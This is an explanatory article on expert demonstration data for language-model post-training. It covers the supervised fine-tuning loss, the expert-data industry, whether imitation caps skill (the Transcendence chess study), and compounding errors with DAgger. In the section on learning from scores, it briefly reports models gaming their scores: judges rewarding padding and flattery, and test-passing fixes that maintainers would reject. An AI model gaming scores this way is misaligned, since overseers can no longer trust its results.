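# Expert demonstration datasets and the ceiling they place on learned judgment

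## What do expert demonstrations contain, and what does a model learn from them?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. A second phase, post-training, makes it useful. Much of the material for that phase is work by experts, such as physicists' worked solutions, lawyers' memos, and programmers' repairs to broken code. Developers hope the model will learn the skill that produced this work. Whether it does, and whether the experts' own ability limits the result, depends first on what the demonstrations contain.

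Experts supply three kinds of record, and a small software bug can illustrate all three. An online shop has a function that adds up a product's ratings and divides by how many there are. When a product has no ratings, the function divides by zero and the page crashes.

A programmer fixes this by adding a check at the top of the function that returns `None`, Python's way of representing "no value", if the list of ratings is empty. The bug report and the fix together make a *demonstration*, a record of an expert doing a task, used as an example to copy.

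Suppose instead that a junior colleague fixes the crash first, by returning 0. The shop now ranks every new product below those rated one star. A reviewer changes the 0 to `None` and adds a note that unrated is different from badly rated. An *expert correction* like this one contains the faulty version, the repair and sometimes the reason for it.

Suppose the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project's code, receives two workable fixes. One puts the check inside the function, and the other puts it in each of the four pages that call the function. The maintainer picks the first, perhaps because with the second, a fifth page added next year would crash again. This verdict is an *expert label*, and it may be stored only as "first better than second". A label can also rank two bad fixes when the data contains no good one.

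### What goes into the loss

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as further training on prompts paired with expert-written responses, and relates it to behaviour cloning. This older technique trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation, with no other signal. A *policy* is the rule, learned or human, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

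*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes the objective out. Let $x$ be the prompt and $s$ the expert's solution, made up of the tokens $s_1$ to $s_T$. The model $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces text one token at a time, so its probability of writing the expert's whole solution is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(s \mid x) = \pi_\theta(s_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(s_2 \mid x, s_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(s_T \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{T-1})$$

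The loss, the number that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here $s_{<t}$ means all the expert's tokens before position $t$. Each term is zero if the model gives the expert's token probability 1, and grows as that probability shrinks.

Suppose the fix for the shop's bug is six tokens long: `if`, `not`, `ratings`, `:`, `return`, `None`. Suppose also that the model gives each of the first five a probability of 0.9. After `return`, it gives 0.6 to `0`, the junior colleague's mistake, and 0.3 to `None`. The first five tokens add about 0.11 each to the loss and `None` adds 1.20, for a total of 1.73. Training then correctly raises the probability of `None` at that point.

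But if somebody had put the junior colleague's fix into the dataset by mistake, the same formula would give a loss of 1.04, lower than for the good fix, and training would raise the probability of `0`. No term in the sum measures whether the shop works, and the sum gives no extra weight to the token that determines whether the fix is correct. If the programmer's comment above the code contains an unusual word that the model gave a probability of 0.05, that word adds 3.0 to the sum, two and a half times as much as `None`.

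Much of the programmer's work never enters the formula. The programmer may have considered returning 0 and seen the problem with the rankings, thought about catching the error further up, and loaded the page afterwards to check. $s$ includes the rejected options, the reason and the outcome only if the programmer wrote them down, in which case they are just more tokens to predict.

A model may learn more than surface features from demonstrations, because the text can contain evidence of the reasons behind an expert's choice. If the prompt includes the code that sorts products by rating, and thousands of demonstrations pair such code with `None` and other code with `0`, then a model can lower its loss by tracking what the choice depends on. But any shortcut that predicts the training examples equally well lowers the loss by the same amount.

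So a falling loss is weak evidence of skill, as measurements in *TMS* (2026) suggest. The paper, which proposes a modified form of fine-tuning, tracked a model through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It recorded the loss on the training solutions and on solutions held back from training, as well as accuracy on two tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and ARC-C (school science questions).

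| Measure | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 1000 | Step 2000 | Step 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, training data | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Loss, held-back data | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| MATH accuracy | 48.1% | 52.5% | 56.5% | 61.2% | 62.4% |
| ARC-C accuracy | 66.9% | 59.1% | 52.3% | 49.5% | 45.2% |

After step 1000, the model got steadily worse at predicting solutions it had not trained on but kept getting better at solving the mathematics problems. Between steps 0 and 5000, it lost about a third of its accuracy on the science questions. The paper uses the table to motivate its own method, so the example isn't neutral, but it does show that copying loss, skill at the task and skill elsewhere need not improve together.

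### A working test of understanding

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of traces of search engine use. In these traces, a person searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The trained model produced text much like the traces, but when given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Despite all the examples, it had not learned when a second search is worth making.

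This suggests that an experimenter can define understanding as success on new cases where copying the form of expert work would fail. Its opposite, *surface imitation*, matches the form but does not perform well on such cases. For the shop's bug, a new case might be a library's program that charges each borrower only their largest late fee. The function that finds this fee crashes when there are no fees. It should return 0, because `None` would break the arithmetic on the bill. A model that has learned to paste in a check and return `None` will write a fix that looks just like the expert's but is wrong.

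Testing on a random sample of unseen bugs would probably miss this, since most of them will resemble the training bugs closely enough for the pasted check to work. The test cases have to be chosen so that copying the form of the check doesn't reproduce its substance. The definition doesn't specify what happens inside the model. It also allows for degrees, since a model might handle the late fees correctly and still get dates wrong.

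### Learning from scores

The main alternative to copying is *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on scores given to its own attempts. The model produces several complete attempts at a prompt, each attempt receives a score, and the update makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This method requires a way to score attempts but no expert demonstrations.

On a *checkable task*, a program can score attempts, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. On other tasks, developers often use a *learned judge*, a model trained to predict experts' verdicts, which can then score any number of attempts without an expert reading them. Verma points out that a learned judge may give high marks to padding and flattery, and that a program, though unaffected by flattery, may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50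 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The junior colleague's fix would get full marks from a test that only checks whether the page loads. Something similar happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes bug reports from open-source projects and grades a model's fix with automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). They would have turned down many of the changes that passed the tests. Their main reason in each case was that the fix did not do its job, broke other code, or was poor-quality code.

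### The market for expertise in 2026

Demand for all this material has created an industry. Its best-known company, Mercor, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and now hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. In November 2026 its chief executive announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, and said Mercor's network had more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Only around 30,000 work in a given week, by Mercor's own figure, which Josh Dzieza reports in *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers.

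Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

The contractors include lawyers, doctors, engineers, bankers, teachers, chefs and police sergeants. Their pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, while thousands of the workers in Dzieza's account were offered $16 an hour to tag videos.

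Dzieza describes what these experts make. Some write a "golden output", the ideal answer to a prompt, which is a demonstration in the sense above. Others write out every step that led to the golden output, as if a chatbot were thinking to itself. This "reasoning trace" includes some of what a finished answer leaves out, but the expert writes it for the model, so it may differ from how the expert actually reached the answer. Many write rubrics, detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain, and others grade answers against them. Other workers review the results, and their corrections can enter the data. On some projects, teams of professionals spend days inventing the emails, slides and forecasts of a fictional company, so that others can give a model tasks to do within it.

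Rubrics are the newer part of the business. Early chatbots learned from example answers and from people's grades of the model's own answers. According to Dzieza, by about the start of 2025 developers were worrying that this approach had reached a plateau, with models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so models could get better at it by trial and error. No such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. To try to create one, the laboratories have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good job consists of. A golden output shows a model one good answer, whereas a rubric can score any number of attempts, including approaches its writer never thought of.

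Writing such criteria well is slow. More than 20 open-source developers built the coding tasks for the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cognition, which makes AI coding tools. They drew the tasks from projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each, and used tests and rubrics to define what they would be willing to merge. Cognition acknowledges that rubric grading is subjective and describes several rounds of quality control. Other experts have less time. One retail specialist told Dzieza that after the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she asked chatbots to help write it, which means some of what laboratories buy as human expertise is already AI output.

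### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People in the field often say that imitation has a built-in limit. Verma argues that a language model trained by imitation can match its demonstrator but not surpass it, and that more demonstrations cannot help because the demonstrations themselves set the limit.

The loss gives this claim some support. Write $q$ for the experts' own policy, the distribution from which their solutions to a prompt come. Averaged over those solutions, the loss splits into two parts:

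$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy of $q$, measures how much the experts' answers vary, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the experts'. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and a model that reaches zero makes the experts' mistakes as often as they do.

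But the claim is vaguer than it sounds, because "the demonstrator" is usually many people. If seven programmers in ten return `None` and three return 0, the loss is lowest for a model that gives those answers in the same proportions. At a low sampling temperature, a setting that favours the most probable output, that model will return `None` nearly every time, which is better than the average programmer in the pool. The model also uses what it learned from its original training text, which the demonstrators did not write. The claim is easier to test when split into three.

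One possible ceiling is on performance, which would mean that a model trained on experts' work cannot do the task better than they do. Testing this requires scoring both the model and the experts on new cases, using a measure of success that does not depend on the experts' opinion, such as whether a program runs or who wins a game.

Another is a ceiling on judgment, meaning that a model trained on experts' work or verdicts cannot tell good work from bad more accurately than the experts can. Doing and judging are separate abilities. Plenty of people who could not have written the shop's fix could say which of two versions gives sensible rankings, and a model that writes good fixes may still be poor at choosing between them. Testing a model's judgment requires comparing its verdicts with later outcomes, such as whether an accepted fix still worked a year later. Measuring its agreement with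 the experts is not enough, because that would penalize the model for being right where they were wrong.

The last ceiling limits what expert-made tests can show, and it could hide a model's success in getting past either of the others. In the METR study, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of them. A model whose work was exactly as good would probably score about 68% too, which is why METR reports its results as a share of this baseline.

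Automated tests can reject good fixes, which is the opposite of the fault that let the junior colleague's fix through. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks, notes that the tests accompanying a change are often too strict because their writers meant them to validate that one change, not every valid solution. If the shop's test requires `None`, a fix that returns a "not yet rated" marker and displays it properly will fail.

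Experts can also run out of prompts that models get wrong. A linguist who had spent a year writing rubrics for such prompts told Dzieza that by late 2025 they were becoming hard to find. The model found the right papers however obscure the theory or language, and the linguist's output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one. The model may have caught up with the linguists on the project, or its remaining errors may have been in places where they did not think to look.

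## Can a model trained to copy people outperform them?

A model trained only to copy people can outperform them, but not by copying them exactly. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect copy never scores higher than the best expert in its training data, and that a small change in how the model picks its answers can remove this limit. The paper also tests the idea on chess.

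### A perfect copy is average

Suppose $k$ experts contribute equally to a dataset. In a situation $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ takes action $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. The data doesn't show which expert took which action, so the loss is lowest for a model that matches their average:

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Now give each action a reward $r(x, y)$, such as the chance of winning after that move. The expected reward of a policy, $R$, is the sum of the rewards weighted by the probabilities the policy gives to each action. That sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their rewards:

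$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that copies a group of experts is right as often as they are on average, so it can't outperform the best of them and usually does noticeably worse. If three experts find the right move 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the copy finds it 60% of the time, and a bigger model or more games by the same three players would not change that.

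The proof assumes that every expert covers every situation and that the experts are equally likely to have supplied any given example. It also assumes that the training data includes every situation in the test, and that the model has unlimited data and can fit any function. Equal coverage is the least realistic assumption, because real experts choose what to work on.

The model also has to answer by sampling, which means choosing each action as often as it expects the experts to choose it. A developer can change this after training by lowering the sampling temperature.

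### Low temperature as a vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024), a shorter account of the same research, describes a man called Ben who has never played chess. He plays in front of an auditorium of weak players, who all shout out the move they would make, and he always plays the loudest suggestion. Each of them blunders now and then, but they rarely all blunder at once, so Ben plays better than anyone in the audience.

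A model at low temperature does something similar. The usual way to apply a temperature $\tau$ is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescale the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the most probable action takes all the probability, which amounts to holding a vote among the experts and always following the winner. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

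The table gives the chance that a model picks the best move in three imaginary positions.

| How the experts choose | Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives 0.5 to the best move and 0.1 to each of five others | 50% | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Each gives 0.4 to the best move and 0.6 to the same wrong move | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| Each gives 0.4 to the best move; half give 0.6 to one wrong move and half to another | 40% | 47% | 61% | 100% |

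Whether experts make the same mistakes matters more than how often they make them. In the bottom two rows, each expert finds the best move 40% of the time. When they all make the same mistake, it wins the vote, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse than any of them. When they split between two mistakes, the best move wins with 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3, even though no expert favours it.

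A model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert if, and only if, it would do so by always choosing the most probable action.

A model can outperform its teacher even when it learns from only one expert. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who knows the best action but, with some probability $\rho$, picks at random from all the options instead. With ten options and $\rho$ at 0.5, the expert picks the best action with probability 0.55 and each of the others with probability 0.05. A model that learns these probabilities and always picks the most probable action will therefore always be right. Removing noise in this way also helps explain why simple statistical models of human judges can outperform the judges. But it doesn't correct habitual mistakes, so a model trained on a chess player who always brings the queen out too early will do the same.

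The proof also covers experts with different specialities. Suppose three experts each answer perfectly in one field and guess evenly among ten options in the other two. On an even mix of questions, each expert is right 40% of the time. On any one question, the specialist puts all their probability on the right answer and the other two spread theirs evenly, so the average gives 0.4 to the right answer and about 0.07 to each wrong one. Sampling from the model is still right only 40% of the time, but its top choice is right in every field. This depends on the non-specialists guessing evenly. If both believed the same popular myth, the average would give the myth two-thirds of the probability, and the model's top choice would be wrong.

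In longer answers, the vote is on each token rather than the whole answer, so the model can miss the most common answer. Suppose four programmers in ten write the same fix for the online shop's bug, starting with `if`. The other six start with `try` and then split evenly among three versions. The most common complete fix has 40% support, but a model that always takes the most probable next token will start with `try` and finish with a fix that only two programmers in ten wrote.

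### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, on games from Lichess, a free chess website whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. One model was trained only on games between players rated below 1000, another on games between players below 1300, and a third on games between players below 1500, which is roughly the average rating on the site. On rating scales of this kind, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them.

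The models saw each game as a line of text containing the moves and the result. They had no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings, and nothing prevented them from writing an illegal move. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached about 1500. They outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the averaging limit predicts. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not do so at any temperature.

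The project began with the observation that Maia 1, an earlier program trained to imitate players rated between 1100 and 1200, consistently played at around 1500.

The idea of a vote fits the opening of a chess game better than later play, because after about move 15 nearly every position is new and no player in the data has "voted" on it. The model has to estimate what a crowd of such players would do from positions that resemble it. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations grouped positions by who was winning, which suggests it had learned some useful measure of resemblance. But this finding describes one layer of the network and doesn't show whether the model estimates the crowd's choice correctly.

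#### Where the gain comes from

A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different places, low temperature should help a lot in a few positions and very little in the rest. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the below-1000 model had played at near-zero temperature. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

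Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, with gains above five percentage points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. In one illustrated position, Black's rook shields the queen from attack, and every move but one loses a lot of material. At temperature 1, the model spreads its probability over several moves. As the temperature falls, the probability concentrates on the one that avoids this loss.

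These are modest improvements per move, but a game in this sample lasted 38 moves on average, and a player who avoids one blunder per game will win many more games. Removing blunders had made the model an average player, though it still found Stockfish's preferred move less than a third of the time.

#### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but that scattered mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players have fewer disagreements for a vote to settle, and more of their weaknesses come from things none of them know.

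As evidence, the paper measures how varied the players' moves were. For every position that appeared more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, it calculates the entropy of the recorded moves and divides it by the maximum possible for the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy was highest in the below-1000 data, lower in the below-1300 data and lowest in the below-1500 data.

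That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Positions this common come mostly from openings and endgames, so the measurement misses most of the middle of the game, where many blunders happen. Entropy also doesn't depend on which moves are good. If 60% of players find the best move and 40% make the same blunder, the entropy is the same as if the percentages were reversed, but a majority vote picks the best move only in the first case.

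There may also be a simpler explanation. All three models were the same size, played without seeing the board, and ended up near 1500. Perhaps a network of that size can't play much better that way, whatever data it learns from. Training larger models on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

Two smaller experiments are consistent with the chess result. In a simulation, five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. This supports the claim that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show that a model outperformed the people who wrote its training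 text, because the experiment didn't test those people.

Zhang and colleagues write that they have no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning", only of a model dropping errors. The mathematics supports their caution. A vote can only pick a move that the experts already play often, so low temperature raises the limit from the average expert to the experts' most common choice. If one expert in twenty has a brilliant idea and the rest agree on something ordinary, low temperature makes the brilliant idea less likely to appear.

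### Two other ways past the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors *skill denoising*. It adds *skill selection*, in which the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it, and *skill generalization*, in which the model combines what different people know to answer questions none of them could.

They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Because the names are fictional, a language model can't know the answers from its original training. Simulated experts, each with their own partly mistaken version of the facts, wrote paragraphs, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on them. They then asked the model to complete facts from the true version.

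#### Denoising

In the denoising experiment, each expert had the right answer for a random fifth of the facts and a random wrong answer for each of the rest. With 100 such experts, the model's top choices were more than 80% correct. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the rest give wrong answers spread over many names, so the right answer is usually the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

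#### Selection

With skill selection, people write more about what they know, so a model that copies them can exceed the averaging limit even at temperature 1. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on an even mix of questions. If both answer every question, a perfect copy also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, the copy scores 78% ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3$), which is higher than either expert's score.

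Abreu and colleagues give the condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the chance that an example of situation $x$ came from $a$, and let $r_x(f_a)$ be the reward that $a$ can expect there. A copy can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

A model trained to copy experts can outperform all of them only if, on average, the expert who does better in a situation also contributes more examples of it. This condition is not sufficient. If a lawyer were better than a cryptographer at everything, including cryptography, and also wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but the model would still be worse than the lawyer.

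In a dataset of expert work, an answer's influence on the model depends on how much text supports it, not how many people believe it. A model will still learn a point of law correctly when most of the public is wrong about it, if lawyers write most of the text on the subject. A company that assigns tasks to experts at random for balance could therefore lower the quality of what the model learns.

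The experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. Even the least disciplined experts left out about four-fifths of the facts in areas they knew nothing about, but those areas made up so much of the whole that most of what they wrote was still wrong. The researchers present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that many people share, but they describe the experts' errors as random replacements, which a vote could also have removed. The experiment therefore shows that a model can assemble scattered knowledge, but it is a weak test of whether selection can overcome a popular mistake.

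#### Generalization

The questions for skill generalization required two facts. One expert may know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another may know that Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government there, but neither can name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died.

Abreu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a model with a billion parameters, on the experts' paragraphs. They also gave it 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which a single expert knew both steps, to teach it the form. It learned nearly all the single facts. It correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions whose steps were known by different experts. Simple shortcuts, such as always naming the most common entity of the right type, would score 20%. Rewording the paragraphs in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

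Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%. Once the model has written "Galadron Abyss", the rest is an ordinary question that some expert has already answered. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns a problem of generalization into one of selection.

The paper's theoretical argument for why models should generalize is based on simplicity. A model could memorize every two-step example, which takes one entry per example. Or it could store each single fact once and learn a rule for chaining them, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed number of entries for the rule. Chaining is simpler when the two-step examples outnumber the facts by more than the number of entries the rule takes, and it also works on new combinations. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 facts, so a learner that always found the simplest solution would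 probably have learned to chain. The real model mostly did not, at least when it had to answer in one step.

All three routes recombine what the experts already knew. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out *skill discovery*, where a model learns to do something nobody in the data could do.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

The post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting text can take far more skill than writing it, so a model trained to copy people might still make discoveries. This challenges the usual reason to expect a limit, which is that people wrote the training text, so a model needs only human ability to predict it perfectly.

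Predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what happened in an experiment, whatever the researchers expected. Predicting a person's next mistake can also take more ability than making it.

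AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they don't understand. They record that a patient who farms bats came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that learns to predict the fever from the earlier part of the notes has to learn something about the disease that the doctors didn't know.

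This is consistent with the averaging limit, which compares the model with whatever process produced the text. In the medical notes, that process includes the patient's illness, since the doctor who wrote "fever" had seen the fever. A doctor who had to guess the rest from the first half of the notes would do worse, and a model could outdo every doctor at that guess even if all it did was imitate the notes perfectly.

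The most serious objection is that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive, even though the task it trained on has a high ceiling. Language models are likewise far from perfect prediction.

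Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, added that a model has limited resources and will use them where they reduce its loss most efficiently. Some human errors are systematic, and often the most efficient way to predict those is to reproduce the process that causes them. Others are as random as lottery numbers. If he is right, a model may end up with much the same weaknesses as the people who wrote its training data, because imitating those weaknesses is efficient.

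Christiano also distinguished two ways a model could become useful. It might develop its own understanding to predict what people write, or it might learn to reproduce the steps of their reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as when people take them. One could compare the two by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. Christiano expected each to be better in some respects, and thought copying human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable work. If so, the reasoning written into expert demonstrations matters more than the answers.

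Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted a narrower version of its claim, that the loss continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level. One complained that the title overstates the argument, because training on a prediction task doesn't settle what kind of thing the model becomes. The same reviewer thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, since developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. The question still matters for supervised fine-tuning, where the model is trained only to predict experts' work.

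The contents of the experts' records therefore matter a great deal. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, writing under the pen name titotal, imagined a far more advanced GPT trained only on every human chess game. Titotal argued that it would become superb at predicting the world champion's moves, but that Stockfish would still easily beat it because its goal would be to play like a human rather than to play well. This is right for a record made up only of people's choices, at least when the model samples from what it has learned, because nothing in such a record rewards finding a better move than the player found.

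But a game record also contains the result. Tom Shlomi replied that if the winner's name came before the moves, a user could ask a good enough predictor to continue a game that White is known to win, and it might then play better than any human. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, an existing system that works this way. It learns from sequences of actions labelled with their final score, and a user who asks for a high score can get better performance than the best sequence in the data.

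titotal was not persuaded, and answered that the model would still be matching patterns in human games, with no guarantee that the patterns continue far beyond the best of them. A program that learns by playing against itself avoids this problem, because it can try a move that no human has played and find out whether it wins.

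## Why does copying fail when demonstrations leave things out?

Expert demonstrations seldom show how to recover from the mistakes a model trained on them will make, because experts seldom make those mistakes themselves. A chess program that plays against itself, by contrast, generates examples of what happens after its own bad moves. Demonstrations also leave out much of what the experts knew when they acted. Collecting more demonstrations in the same way won't fix either problem.

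### How small mistakes add up

Suppose an engineer trains a policy to steer a car by copying a careful driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training pictures show the road from there. The policy copies the driver well, but now and then it steers slightly too far to the right. The camera then shows a view that was rare in training, so the policy becomes more likely to make a second mistake, and the car drifts towards the ditch.

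When a policy learns by imitation, its actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's total error can therefore grow with the square of the length of the task. Most uses of machine learning don't have this problem; for example, a program that misreads the postcode on one envelope is no more likely to misread the next.

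The argument is short. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the chance that the policy would act differently from the expert at step $t$, in the situations that the expert reaches, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over all the steps. Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the situations the expert would have been in, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and at worst every remaining step costs 1. So

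$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = eT^2$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, $eT^2$ is 100, so the bound allows a policy that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time to fail at every step. The bound is loose, since the middle sum is only 50.5 if the error rate is constant, but that sum also grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote an exact formula for a series of two-way choices in which a mistake reverses every later choice until another mistake reverses them back. With the same error rate and number of steps, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

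The table compares this example with two simpler cases, all with an error rate of 0.01.

| Steps | Mistakes if each affects only its own step | If each lasts until the next mistake | If the first is never put right | $eT^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 | 10,000 |

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". For the car, it would work like this:

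1. The expert drives, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the engineer records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The engineer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and goes back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take control some of the time, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in testing.

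The extra cost is now at most about $uTe$, where $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the policy drives the first few steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step, and it takes $T$ such moves to get from the expert driving the whole journey to the policy driving all of it. If $u$ is 3, a policy with an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps costs at most about 3 more than the expert, instead of up to 100 more.

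This depends on the expert being able to recover. A good driver on a wide road can correct a bad turn of the wheel in a few steps, so $u$ is small. But on a cliff road, one bad turn may ruin the rest of the journey, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. The error rate here is also measured over the situations that the policies themselves reach, and being right 99% of the time across all of those may be harder than on the expert's route. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows with $uT$, and some technical conditions on the loss.

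Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a 3D racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Its main drawback is that the expert has to stay available throughout training. An expert who has sold a developer a thousand finished solutions has usually moved on to other work. The nearest equivalent to DAgger for a language model is to have experts correct the model's own attempts.

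### Does a longer task really make copying worse?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the usual way of training on demonstrations is often better than the $T^2$ result suggests. For over a decade, researchers had taken that result as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger.

The older analysis measures a policy by its average error per step, which doesn't show how the errors are spread across episodes. One policy might have a 1% chance of error at every step. Another might copy the expert perfectly in 99 episodes out of 100 and get every step wrong in the other one. Both have an error rate of 1%, but if episodes last 100 steps, the first policy makes at least one mistake in about 63% of them and could fail in most of those, while the second fails in only one episode in 100.

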